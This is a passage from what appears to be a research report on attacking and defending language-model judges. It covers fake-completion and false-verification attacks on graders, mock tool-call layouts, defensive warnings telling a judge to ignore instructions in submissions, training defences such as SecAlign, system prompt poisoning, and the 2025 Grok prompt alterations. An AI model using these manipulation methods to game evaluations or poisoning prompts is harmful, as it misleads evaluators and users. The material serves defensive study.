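If a template will be public, it helps to know whether some templates resist attack better than others. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares templates using RobustJudge, a framework for running many attacks and defences on the same judges. The comparison covered translation tasks and four downloadable judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters each.

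Three attacks were delivered through the submission, and none requires the attacker to see the template. Fake completion makes the marking look already finished. Fake reasoning adds an invented assessment in the submission's favour. The combined attack joins several manipulations.

Success rates varied widely with the template. Fake completion never succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B under the Arena-Hard template but succeeded 73.3% of the time under a template from Google's Vertex platform. Against Mistral 7B, it succeeded 37.5% of the time under a short "vanilla" template and 96.3% of the time under Arena-Hard's.

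Li and colleagues then searched for a better template. They examined nine existing templates and found six kinds of component: the judge's role, the instruction to score or compare, a request that the judge write its own answer first, the criteria, a request for an explanation, and the format of the verdict. They searched by coordinate ascent, trying alternatives for one component while holding the other five fixed, keeping the best, and moving on to the next. They started from the Arena-Hard template and cycled through the components three times, using one judge (OpenChat 3.5), one attack (fake completion) and one language pair (Chinese to English). They then tested the result on five more language pairs and on the other attacks and judges.

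The table gives the attack success rate averaged over the three attacks. These averages are calculated from the individual rates because a few of the printed averages are slightly off.

| Judge | Vanilla | Arena-Hard | Google Vertex | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat 3.5 | 11.0% | 2.1% | 3.1% | 6.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 11.7% | 15.4% | 9.7% | 3.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 40.3% | 61.7% | 44.3% | 17.5% |
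| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.4% | 1.1% | 42.8% | 1.1% |

Across all four judges, the optimised template let about 7% of attacks succeed, compared with 19% to 25% for the others. This is a real gain for a search that takes little compute. But on OpenChat the template did worse than two of the three existing ones, although Li and colleagues write that it "consistently outperforms" them. In one version of the text, they give those two templates' attack success rates as 20.08% and 23.06%, but their table lists 2.08% and 3.06%.

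They tuned the template with OpenChat as the judge, starting from one of the two better templates. A search that keeps only improvements should not produce a worse template than it started with, at least on its own tuning data. Most likely the new template suited the Chinese-to-English examples but did worse on other languages.

No existing template was best for every judge. Arena-Hard's was the safest of the three for Llama and OpenChat but the least safe for Mistral, so an evaluator has to test the template and the judge together. The attacks were also ready-made. Li and colleagues print the optimised template in full, but they do not report what happens when an attacker tests attacks on it beforehand.

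Adding protective text to a template helped much less than changing its components. In a separate test on translation, about 60% of attacks succeeded with no defence. Quotation marks around the submission, a reminder of the task after it, and a warning about manipulation each left the rate between 61% and 64%. Re-tokenisation, which breaks words into unusual pieces before they reach the judge, reduced the rate to 16.8% but preserved only about 30% of the judge's normal scoring on honest submissions. A language model used as a detector reduced the rate to 27.3% but rejected a third of the honest submissions.

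### A commercial judge with a private template

Alibaba sells a judging service, PAI-Judge, whose instructions customers cannot see. Li and colleagues submitted an irrelevant text with various attacks attached. The overall score stayed at 2.0 with each of the standard manipulations, including the combined attack. They then added a long run of meaningless characters to a text that an automated attack had refined through repeated rewriting, and it scored 8.0. The characters had no effect when they followed the plain text. PAI-Judge-Plus, which uses a larger model, resisted for longer, but its scores also rose sharply as the added string approached 2,000 letters. The researchers told Alibaba before they published.

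This case study shows that a private template did not prevent a successful attack, but it covers individual examples, so it gives no success rate. It cannot show whether keeping the template private helped against the standard attacks, because Alibaba trained the judge model specially for marking and may also filter submissions.

### Whether to hide the template

Hiding a template makes it harder to counterfeit. The weaker results for partial copies suggest that this could help considerably with a judge like the 2023 GPT-4. It would do little against fake completion and similar attacks, which work without the template. Hiding the identity of the judge model might help more, since the optimised reply did so badly on GPT-3.5, although an attacker could tune one reply against several likely judges.

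Secret prompts also leak. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes a list of the ten main risks for applications that use language models. According to one entry, *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, a system prompt "should not be considered a secret", and developers should not use it as a security control. OWASP is less concerned about disclosure of the wording than about developers putting sensitive data such as passwords in the prompt, or relying on it for tasks such as checking a user's permissions. It advises them to keep sensitive data elsewhere and to enforce critical controls with ordinary code outside the model.

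OWASP adds that attackers can almost certainly work out many of a prompt's rules and format restrictions just by using the application and watching its replies, but it gives no success rates. The foundation issued a new edition of the list on August 4, 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). The category is now called "hidden context exposure" and covers any text not meant for users that an attacker can read back, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*.

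The software around a model can leak system prompts without involving the model at all. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2741* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, reports that one version of Open WebUI, a web interface for language models, sent administrators' system prompts to the browser of any ordinary user who logged in.

A judge's prompt is probably harder to extract than a chatbot's, because an attacker can send a chatbot message after message and read every reply, while a benchmark entrant may get back only a score. The protection is weaker if the pipeline also returns the judge's written explanation, because a submission could ask the judge to repeat its instructions. Any reference answer in the completed request might leak the same way, which would spoil the question for future use. An evaluator can publish the template with its blanks empty and still keep the answer key private.

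Publishing a template lets other researchers repeat an evaluation and see what the judge rewarded. When the template is hidden, they cannot tell whether a higher score reflects a better model or a more lenient rubric. Outsiders can also look for faults in published text, which is one reason a company might publish its prompts, as xAI has done for its chatbot Grok. Researchers discovered the null-model attack because the benchmark templates were public, and Li and colleagues could compare and improve templates for the same reason. On PAI-Judge, Li and colleagues could only try examples and look at the scores.

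The case for publishing the template seems stronger for a public leaderboard than for a private test that runs once and returns only scores to the entrants. In the private test, hiding the template has fewer drawbacks and may help. A possible compromise is to publish the wording but mark the start and end of each submission with new random labels, which no one can copy in advance. Li and colleagues got a poor result with quotation marks, but those were fixed and easy to guess, so the result does not rule out random labels.

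An evaluator who hides a template may never learn that it has leaked, because a successful counterfeit would look like a high score. It would be prudent to test the template beforehand with attackers who have a full copy.

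## Separating submissions from the judge's instructions: the mock tool call test

Presenting a submission as a tool result made judges easier to manipulate in about half of the comparisons in a May 2026 test by Gros and Gleave, of the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI. They had expected it to protect the judges. The method seemed promising because tool results rank lowest in the instruction hierarchy, and because the provider's software adds the role labels, which a test-taker normally cannot write. Quotation marks, reminders and warnings rely on wording inside a message, and a submission can contain wording too. These measures barely protected the judges in Li and colleagues' translation test.

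A tool is a function, such as a web search, that the surrounding software runs when a model requests it. The software returns the output in a message with the tool role. In a mock tool call, the pipeline runs no function and writes both sides of the exchange itself. It writes a request for the candidate's submission as if the judge had made it, adds a tool result containing the submission, and sends the whole exchange to the judge, which only has to give a verdict.

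In an encouraging earlier test, Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024, *SecAlign*) passed data to OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini through a dummy tool, and a command to ignore earlier instructions succeeded only 1% of the time. But they tested only one model and one simple attack, and didn't include any marking tasks.

### Five layouts and 1,890 attack searches

Gros and Gleave arranged the same marking request in five ways.

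| Layout | Judge's instructions | Submission | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| User only | User message | User message | None |
| System and user | System message | User message | None |
| Tool | System message | Tool result | None |
| System warning | System message | User message | In the system message |
| Tool with warning | System message | Tool result | In the system message and the tool's description |

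The evaluator warns the judge that the submission may be hostile and tells it to treat the submission as text to evaluate and to ignore any instructions inside it.

The seven judges were OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemma 4 26B, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-flash and Qwen3-8B. All ran on default settings, and with those settings only the Qwen models reported extended reasoning before answering.

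The test has three tasks. On GSM8K maths problems, the attacker wins if the judge marks a text with no solution in it CORRECT. On MT-Bench, the attacker's text must score at least 5 out of 10. On Arena-Hard, it must beat an answer from OpenAI's o3-mini outright, and the attacker does not know which of the two answers will appear first.

Another language model wrote the attacks. It proposed a text, the pipeline tried the text on 20 questions, and the attacker model received the success rate and a few of the judge's replies before proposing another. After seven turns, Gros and Gleave tested the best text on 60 new questions. They used three attacker models with six random seeds each, so every combination of judge, task and layout had 18 separate searches, for a total of 1,890. Searching separately for each layout makes the comparison fairer than using a fixed set of attacks, since a text written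 for one layout may fail in another for incidental reasons. Each attack, like the null model's reply, was the same text for every question. Adding manipulation to a real but weak answer might give different results.

Gros and Gleave also tested the judges on honest submissions. On the maths problems, every judge was at least 99.5% accurate in every layout. The clearest exception was Qwen3-8B on Arena-Hard, which preferred a weak model's answer about 16% of the time in the ordinary layouts and 33% or 39% of the time in the tool layouts. The tool layouts therefore seem to have made it a worse judge even without an attack.

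### Results on the maths problems

The table gives the average share of new questions on which an attack succeeded.

| Judge | User only | System and user | Tool | System warning | Tool with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 28% | 43% | 60% | 2% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 71% | 75% | 97% | 65% | 94% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 58% | 66% | 91% | 36% | 28% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 43% | 57% | 91% | 52% | 85% |
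| Gemma 4 26B | 48% | 26% | 53% | 34% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-flash | 50% | 52% | 80% | 36% | 68% |
| Qwen3-8B | 89% | 91% | 100% | 81% | 99% |

For GPT-5.4, the attack success rates ran in the opposite order from what an evaluator would expect from the hierarchy. Attacks succeeded 28% of the time with everything in one user message, 43% with the instructions moved to the system message, and 60% with the submission also moved to a tool result. Neither increase is conclusive by itself, because the 18 searches varied so much. A rough calculation from the published spread gives the first increase a margin of about 26 points either way, and the 95% interval for the second runs from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 38. Together, the two increases total 32 points, with an interval from 13 to 50, so the tool layout was very probably worse than the single-message layout.

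The warning in the system message cut the rate of successful attacks on GPT-5.4 from 43% to 2% when the submission was in the user message. When the submission was a tool result, the same warning made no measurable difference (63% with it and 60% without it).

These averages understate the danger from a persistent attacker, who can keep the one text that works best. In the system-and-user layout, the best quarter of searches each found a text that fooled GPT-5.4 on about 90% or more of new questions. In the tool layout, the figure was 97%. With the system warning, at least three-quarters of searches found nothing that worked.

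Across all tasks, Gros and Gleave made 60 comparisons between a tool layout and an ordinary one. The tool layout was clearly worse in 29, clearly better in one, and not clearly different in 30. Seventeen of the 29 came from maths, seven from Arena-Hard and five from MT-Bench. If layout made no difference, chance would produce about three clear results in 60, split between the two directions. The single improvement, for Gemma on maths with the warning in place, could therefore easily be luck, but the 29 worse results could not. Qwen3-8B, the smallest judge, accounts for nine of the 29. The results are still heavily one-sided without it, with 20 clearly worse, one clearly better and 30 not clearly different.

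The warning helped with GPT-5.4 but made no clear difference in most other cases. In 42 comparisons with and without it, results improved in seven, worsened in three and were inconclusive in 32. Sonnet's rate in the tool layout fell from 91% to 28%, while Haiku's fell only from 91% to 85%, which is within the margin of error. An evaluator who tested the warning only on Sonnet would have greatly overestimated its effect on Haiku, even though the same company makes both models.

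### Scores the judge did not give

The warning seemed to do harm in three cases, all with the tool layout on MT-Bench, and the parser may have caused all three. The parser takes the first bracketed number in a reply, which may be one the judge is only quoting from the attack. Gros and Gleave repeated the MT-Bench searches with a parser that takes the last number instead, and told the attacker models about the change. Sonnet's attack success rates were as follows.

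| Parser | User only | System and user | Tool | System warning | Tool with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 81% | 80% | 82% | 89% | 91% |
| Last number | 1% | 2% | 21% | 0% | 0% |

With the first parser, Sonnet looks like one of the most easily manipulated judges in the study, and the warning seems to make it worse, perhaps because a warned judge is more likely to point out the manipulation and quote it. With the second parser, Sonnet resists almost all attacks outside the plain tool layout, and in that layout the warning stops the rest. For Sonnet on this task, changing one line of code reduced the measured success of attacks more than any rearrangement of the prompt.

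The inflated rates had also hidden the layout's effect. The tool layout was clearly worse in five of 18 MT-Bench comparisons with the first-number parser and in 11 with the last-number parser. Using the last-number results would raise the overall count from 29 of 60 to 35.

The new parser did not protect every judge. Attacks on Qwen3-8B still succeeded 95% of the time in the tool layout. Taking the last number can also fail, since an attacker could try to make the judge quote the attack at the end of its reply. A structured reply with a single score field would probably be safer.

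Haiku had a different parsing problem. It often put an extra word inside the brackets, so the standard parser could read between 32% and 72% of its replies to honest submissions, depending on the layout. A more tolerant parser read at least 96%. Because an unreadable reply counted as a failed attack, Haiku seemed to become safer in the tool layout, where its rate fell from 91% to 61%. Gros and Gleave left these results out of the comparison, which is why they had 60 comparisons and not 63. (They did keep Haiku in the count for the warning, and it supplies one of the three apparent harms.)

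### Pairwise judging

Arena-Hard was the hardest task to attack. Six of the seven judges had average rates of 13% or less in every layout, while the seventh, Qwen3-8B, exceeded 50% in the tool layouts. In 2024, by contrast, the null model's optimised reply scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard with GPT-4 as the judge, although that search was more thorough and its reply imitated the template.

Part of the judges' resistance came from the attacker not knowing the order of the submissions. If the order is random, a fixed text that argues for one position can win only about half the time. Gros and Gleave repeated the searches for the two GPT models with the attack always in second place, and told the attacker so. Against GPT-5.4-mini, the attack's success rate rose from 3% to 42% with the system warning and from 11% to 25% in the tool layout. They describe the increases as slight, which is accurate for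 GPT-5.4 but not for the smaller model. Randomizing the order and keeping it secret from entrants is therefore a real part of the protection, and it adds no overhead.

### Commands and claims

The successful attacks on maths grading usually repeated the desired verdict, then added either a claim that some earlier process had verified the answer or a statement presented as coming from an authority. Gros and Gleave speculate that models trust such claims more in a tool result because of their training. Top search results and program outputs are usually right, and often more reliable than the user. A model could therefore learn to ignore commands in tool results but still accept the information in them as true.

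The instruction hierarchy does not cover this second habit. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a training project at OpenAI, write the rule as a shrinking set of permitted replies:

$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if } B_{i-1} \cap C_i \neq \emptyset \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The model works down from the most trusted role. *B*ᵢ₋₁ is the set of replies that the higher roles allow, and *C*ᵢ is the set that satisfies role *i*'s instructions. If the two sets overlap, the model keeps the overlap. Otherwise, it ignores role *i*. If a submission contains an instruction to pass it, that instruction conflicts with the evaluator's criteria, so the model ignores it. But a false report of a successful check contains no instruction, so the rule doesn't remove it. The judge can then follow the evaluator's instructions perfectly and still reach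 the wrong verdict, because it applies the right criteria to a false premise.

Ye and colleagues found that models may also fail to register the tool label. They wrapped the same passages of web text in the tags for five roles and trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's internal state which tag surrounded the text. Because only the tags differed, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. The researchers then put user messages from 200 real conversations inside tool tags. On four models, the classifiers still gave the text a 76–88% probability of being user text and less than a 20% probability of being tool output, because the style of the writing affected the model's internal state more than the tag did.

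They call this role confusion, and it predicts which attacks work. In 1,000 attempts to make an AI agent leak a file, the success rate was 2% when the injected command registered as least like user text and 70% when it registered as most like it. Attackers could make a command register as more like user text by stating that it came from the user.

Role confusion explains why a tool label might not protect a judge, but not why the label would make things worse. It is also hard to reconcile with Gros and Gleave's account, which depends on the judge noticing that the submission is a tool result. Both explanations could be true if the label has a weak effect on commands and a stronger one on factual claims, but no one has tested this by running the classifiers on the maths-grading attacks.

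The order of the text may also have contributed. The evaluator's request to evaluate the response comes after the submission in the ordinary maths layouts but before it in the tool layouts, where the submission is the last thing the judge reads. Gros and Gleave did not try a tool layout with a closing reminder. It is unclear whether models treat a tool call invented by the pipeline like one they made themselves. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) raises a similar limitation of IHEval, an earlier test of the hierarchy whose tool tasks also use messages written in advance.

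The maths attacks succeeded far less often when Gros and Gleave replayed them on GPT-5.4-mini with its reasoning effort set to medium. The success rate fell from 97% to 27% in the tool layout and from 71% to 25% in the user-only layout, nearly closing the gap between them. With the warning, the rates were 8% in the tool layout and 11% in the user-only layout. However, the attacker models had developed the attacks against the judge's default setting, and a new search would probably find better ones.

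### Marking the text and retraining the model

Evaluators who cannot change the judge model can do more to set the submission apart from their instructions. Gros and Gleave suggest Spotlighting, a method by Hines and others that adds delimiters, inserts marks throughout the untrusted text, or encodes it. Marks throughout the text are harder to escape than a pair of quotation marks, but they alter the work being assessed, which could be a problem when the judge is grading style or code. The sandwich defence repeats the evaluator's instructions after the submission. Guo and colleagues found that it made OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini more robust but slightly less capable. After they trained the same model to follow the hierarchy, adding measures of this kind helped little, and some made it both less robust and less capable.

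*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) takes the more ambitious approach of retraining the model, aiming for something similar to a parameterised database query. The application supplies the prompt and the data separately, and a front end joins them with reserved separators after removing any imitations of those separators from the data. The researchers then fine-tune the model on examples in which the data contains an extra instruction and the correct response ignores it. The front end can enforce the separators as a database would, but fine-tuning only makes the model more likely to respect them. Hand-written attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time, but an attack optimised with the model's own gradients still succeeded 58% of the time on a Llama model, down from 97%.

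SecAlign, by an overlapping team, also shows the model what a bad response looks like. For each request *x* with an injected instruction, the training data contains a response *y*_w to the real instruction and a response *y*_l to the injected one. For each response, let *r* be the logarithm of its probability under the model in training, minus the same logarithm under the original model. Training minimises

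$$\log\left(1 + e^{-\beta (r_w - r_l)}\right)$$

where *r*_w and *r*_l are the values of *r* for the good and bad responses, and β is a constant that sets how strongly the training holds the model to the original. The loss falls as the good response becomes more likely than it was in the original model and the bad one less likely. The strongest attacks succeeded 27% and 45% of the time on two models trained with StruQ, and 1% and 8% of the time with SecAlign.

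Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) later found in *Meta-SecAlign* that applying the SecAlign recipe to Llama 3.3 70B cut its success on ordinary agent tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark from 59.8% to 6.2%. The training examples had always put the injected instruction at the end of the data, so the model had learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, including the user's real request. The researchers put about half of the injections at the start instead and had the original model write the training responses. Success then rose to 84.5%.

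The results for commercial models, which received the untrusted data through a dummy tool, are especially relevant to judges. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time against GPT-5 and 2.3% against Gemini 3 Pro. On SEP, a benchmark that places stray instructions in text the model is supposed to process, the rates were 52.6% and 74.6%. Grading submissions resembles SEP more than AgentDojo, so a model's good record as an agent is weak evidence of how it will do as a judge.

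The Meta-SecAlign model's rate on SEP was 4.0%. It receives all external content, including web pages and tool outputs, in a new input role and is trained to ignore instructions there. It is also better at reading instructions without obeying them, which a judge often has to do. It correctly paraphrased 78.9% of imperative sentences, compared with 19.8% for the original model. Anyone can download it, but it is much weaker than GPT-5. It scored 48.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, against GPT-5's 85.1%, so an evaluator would be trading accuracy for resistance. An attack optimised against it still succeeded 47.1% of the time, and Chen and colleagues state that they have not solved prompt injection.

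OpenAI's IH-Challenge trains models directly to follow the instruction hierarchy. Each exercise puts a simple rule in a trusted message, such as never to reveal a password, and an attacker model writes a less trusted message to break it. Ordinary code checks whether the rule held, because a judge model might be manipulated. Average robustness over 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. OpenAI also paid 127 people to attack the models, usually with a bounty of $510 on each combination of system and task. They succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original GPT-5-Mini and 11.7% against the trained version, or 7.1% when a second copy of the model checked the replies. The trained model did slightly worse in ordinary chat. The success rate of an attacker model trained specifically against it also rose steadily, though more slowly when the second copy checked the replies.

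Newer methods mostly vary the training examples or the number of ranks. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) uses programs to carry out two competing text-processing instructions, producing the good and bad responses for training. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five ranks. It also tests an architectural change that adds a role signal to each token, and finds that this mainly affects how readily the model refuses, not how accurately it resolves conflicts. Like IH-Challenge, both methods teach models what to do when instructions conflict. This may not make a judge more sceptical of a false claim that its work is already done, and nobody has repeated the mock tool call test on these models.

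Recent judges can ignore a submission's claims about grading when told to. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (November 2026) took 300 wrong answers, added a false note of verification, a fake system message or a plain claim that the answer was correct, and told every judge to ignore such claims. Most did, and their accuracy often rose. Haiku's rose from 74.6% to 88.1% with the false note, apparently because it took the note as evidence against the answer. However, these texts were fixed, with no attacker refining them. Fake citations, which look like part of an honest answer, still changed about 30% of each generative judge's verdicts.

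### Trusted positions and influence

In the 2026 mock tool call test, attacks on maths grading usually did better from the least trusted position than from the one above it, so text in a more trusted position of the instruction hierarchy does not always have more influence. In Maloyan's work, system-prompt attacks were more successful. The two findings are compatible, because none of the attackers in the 2026 test could write in the system message. But the advantage of a system-prompt attack has to be measured, because it cannot be inferred from the ranking of roles.

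Influence also varies within the system prompt. Ye and colleagues found that the later text came, the less strongly it registered as system text, and that inserting system tags made no difference. An attacker's sentence might therefore have more effect near the start of a long template than near the end, so it matters more that the 2025 experiment did not report where its attack text was placed. The effect of the evaluator's own additions is also uncertain. A warning in the system message is in the most trusted position a developer can normally use, but when the submission was in the user message, the warning's effect on maths grading ranged from a 41-point fall for GPT-5.4 to an inconclusive 8-point rise for Gemma.

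Evaluators therefore have to test a layout with the judge, parser and reasoning setting they will use. In Gros and Gleave's results, changing any one of the three changed which layout was safest.

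## Altered system prompts: poisoning tests and the changes to Grok

In the mock tool call test, every attacker faced a judge whose instructions were intact. Guo and Cai (2025), in *System Prompt Poisoning*, study an attacker who changes the instructions themselves. They are concerned with language models in general, of which judges are one use. The attacker edits the system prompt once and then needs no further contact with the system, because the application sends the altered prompt with every request until somebody removes it. In the notation used earlier for judges, the attacker replaces the context *C* with a poisoned version, *C*′:

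$$E_i \leftarrow P_{LLM}(x_i \oplus C') \quad \text{for every later item } x_i$$

When a system prompt is poisoned, the submissions *x*ᵢ can all be honest. Maloyan and Namiot's system-prompt attacks are an example, and used instructions to make the judge disregard its rubric. A poisoned prompt can also contain a criterion that is consistent with the rest of the prompt.

### A deduction of 0.3

In an example from Guo and Cai, a model scores how positive or negative texts are. An attacker adds one line to the system prompt, and the model lowers every score by 0.3.

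Suppose the scores run from 0 to 1 and a text needs 0.6 to pass. Every text that deserved at least 0.6 but less than 0.9 now fails. The ranking hardly changes, because every text loses 0.3 except those near the bottom that scored less than that to begin with. Someone who looks only at that run has little reason to be suspicious. Comparing the scores with an earlier run or with human ratings would expose the drop, but a correlation coefficient, a common measure of agreement, would not, because it stays the same when every score falls by the same amount.

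Deducting the same amount from every score wouldn't help a company beat a rival on the same leaderboard, but it could help someone who wants a product to miss a fixed threshold. Adding the same amount could help a product reach one. Even a one-point deduction on a ten-point scale, which Maloyan and Namiot would have counted as a failed attack, could decide the result for every submission near the pass mark.

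An attacker who wants to harm only one competitor needs a prompt that leaves the model's behavior normal the rest of the time. Pham and Le (2026) built such prompts for chat assistants in *PARASITE*. The prompt looks harmless, and the model answers most questions well but gives the attacker's chosen response to particular questions, such as whom to vote for. Their program needs no access to the model's weights. It first searches broadly for a prompt whose overall meaning has the desired effect, then improves the wording gradually.

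Pham and Le did not attack judges, but an evaluator who relies on spot checks could easily miss the same kind of attack on one. If a hidden condition affected one question in the imaginary benchmark of 500 questions and 20 models, it would distort 20 of the 10,000 verdicts. A random check of 50 verdicts would miss all 20 about 90% of the time.

### Poisoning tests without success rates

Guo and Cai tried four attack strategies on reasoning models and models that answer directly, using tasks in mathematics, coding, logical reasoning and language processing. They found poisoning feasible on both kinds of model without a jailbreak (a trick for getting past a model's safety training).

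The attacks also kept working when the user's prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. By contrast, the attacks on maths grading that Gros and Gleave replayed on GPT-5.4-mini were much less successful when the judge reasoned for longer. A plausible explanation is that reasoning lets a judge notice a conflict between the submission and the judge's instructions. If somebody has altered the instructions, there may be no conflict to notice, and the judge reasons from the wrong criteria.

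Guo and Cai rate the effects of their attacks only qualitatively, in both the October 2025 version of their paper and the first version from May. Their work supports the claim that poisoning is practical, but it gives no success rate to compare with Maloyan and Namiot's.

### Routes to the prompt

An outsider first has to reach the prompt, and Guo and Cai describe several ways to do it. A flaw in the application may let an attacker change the stored text. A third-party library may supply or modify the prompt. An attacker who can intercept traffic between the application and the model may edit the request. A trojanised package, which hides malicious code in ordinary-looking software, can rewrite the prompt after a developer installs it.

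If an attacker edits the stored prompt, an evaluator can find the change by comparing the file with an approved copy. But if the attacker intercepts the traffic and alters the prompt, or a malicious library adds text after the program has read the file, the file stays unchanged, and the evaluator can find the change only by checking a record of what reached the model.

An employee with ordinary permissions can alter a system prompt without using any of these routes. In 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had to explain three episodes in which its chatbot Grok ran on instructions that the company disowned. Staff or internal code were responsible for at least two of them. Because Grok was a public chatbot and not an evaluation judge, the episodes are evidence of how prompts get altered, but not of how evaluation scores are affected.

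### Grok in February, May and July 2025

In February, somebody at xAI added an instruction for Grok to ignore sources stating that Musk or Donald Trump spreads misinformation. Users of X, Musk's social network, found the line in the system prompt, which xAI let them read. According to Fortune (2025), the xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had thought the change would help and had not asked anyone to confirm it. He said the company reverted it as soon as people pointed it out.

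eWeek reported that Babuschkin also said code reviewers had missed the change and that Musk had no part in it. So xAI did have a review process. But code reviewers mostly look for mistakes that would break a program, and a sentence of plain English in a system prompt won't break one. Reviewers have to work out how the sentence will affect the model's behavior, which takes a different skill and usually requires running the model.

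The second change came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14 and affected the Grok account that replies to posts on X. In a statement printed by IT-Online, xAI called it an unauthorised modification that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok began to write about "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions unrelated to the country. Users noticed, and the replies returned to normal after a few hours, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*.

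xAI explained less about this change than about the one in February. It did not name the person responsible, as Neowin noted, or explain how that person had been able to alter the prompt. It did admit that whoever made the edit had circumvented its review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. In February, reviewers had missed a bad line, whereas in May someone went around them. Better-trained reviewers might have prevented the first change but could have done nothing about the second.

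xAI then announced three remedies. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the public could comment on every change. It would add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without a review. And it would set up a team to watch around the clock for faulty answers that its automated systems had missed.

Less than two months later, Grok posted antisemitic comments and praised or invoked Hitler. This time there were two changes to consider. xAI had made the first openly over the July 4 weekend, when it updated Grok's published instructions to tell it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, according to Czopek's (2025) article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*

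xAI blamed a different change. According to its statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, an update to an upstream code path at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 had unexpectedly brought a set of deprecated instructions back into use. ("Upstream" code runs earlier in the chain, before the request reaches the model.) The old instructions led Grok to copy the tone and context of the posts it was answering, including extremist ones, The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior* explained. xAI maintained that the underlying language model was not at fault.

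Both accounts could be true, since instructions to be less cautious and to match the tone of other people's posts could easily reinforce each other. Outsiders would need the full prompt and the same version of the model to tell how much each instruction contributed.

If xAI's account is right, a programmer unintentionally changed Grok's instructions on July 7 by changing other code. Evaluation pipelines can fail in the same way because they also build each request from parts. If an evaluator requires a second person to approve every edit to the template file but lets anyone alter the code that fills it in, someone can still change the judge's instructions without approval.

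### What became of xAI's remedies

xAI did publish the prompts, but at first the published files were incomplete. Among the instructions it blamed for the July posts was one describing Grok as blunt and unafraid to offend. The software developer Simon Willison looked for that text in the published history and could not find it. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, concluded that the company's manual process for publishing prompts was inadequate, and proposed that the public files update automatically whenever xAI deployed a new prompt.

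This is a serious weakness in the remedy. Someone who checked the public files on July 8 would have seen the line about politically incorrect claims but not the text xAI later identified as the cause. Even a valid signature would have proved only that xAI wrote the files, not that Grok was using them.

Willison's post also relays a report that Grok 4 Heavy, an expensive version of the chatbot, refused to show its prompt. That would have been a reversal for xAI, whose co-founder had defended leaving prompts unprotected. But Willison added that the refusal might have been a display fault and that one apparent leak of the prompt might have come from a web search, so the report is weak evidence that xAI had abandoned its policy.

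xAI kept publishing its prompts after July. On July 15, it announced that it had changed them again because Grok, when asked for its opinion, sometimes searched for what Musk or the company had said and aligned itself with that. Willison (2025) matched the announcement to an edit in the public files that added an instruction to base answers on independent analysis. An outsider could therefore connect the stated reason to the exact words that changed, which nobody could have done for the May edit when it happened.

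By November, xAI was regularly releasing the full prompts for its Grok products, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025). The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found no such transparency for the leading models of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a third-party listing, shows that xAI's prompt repository was still public in May 2026. The listing doesn't establish that the files matched the prompts in use, and the events of July 2025 are a good reason not to assume they did.

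Neowin described xAI as the first frontier AI company to make such prompts public, but Anthropic had been publishing the prompts for its Claude website and mobile apps since August 2024. Those prompts do not apply to requests through Anthropic's API, the interface that lets other companies' software use the model and that an automated evaluation would normally use. Willison also found that the published text left out the descriptions of Claude's tools. The xAI files are more useful to an evaluator in one respect, because they include text that xAI puts in front of requests to some Grok models through the API. A developer who uses one of these models as a judge can at least see that xAI's text comes before the evaluation template.

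Much less evidence is available about the other two remedies, because outsiders can see the prompts xAI publishes but cannot watch its staff review changes. The July episode suggests that the new checks, if they were in place, did not cover code that altered the prompt indirectly.

By xAI's account, the faulty update to Grok was live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. on July 8. The company had noticed undesired responses that morning, at least three hours before the shutdown. That evening, the Grok account credited "the millions of users on X" with helping xAI identify problems quickly, in a post quoted by Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025). xAI's monitoring team may have raised the alarm before users did, but the company has not published a record that would show whether it did.

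Users played a large part in detecting these faults. A judge's individual outputs usually don't get that scrutiny, because people may read only the average score. Two of the Grok changes also produced answers bizarre or repellent enough to attract attention. A change that made Grok slightly less favourable to one company's products might have taken far longer to discover, and deducting 0.3 from every score is closer to that kind of change.

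### Prompts from a shared library

Some developers take their prompts from a public library, which could let strangers tamper with the system prompt. LangChain, which makes tools for building applications with language models, runs such a library as part of LangSmith, its platform for testing, monitoring and evaluating those applications. An evaluator could reasonably keep a judge's template there.

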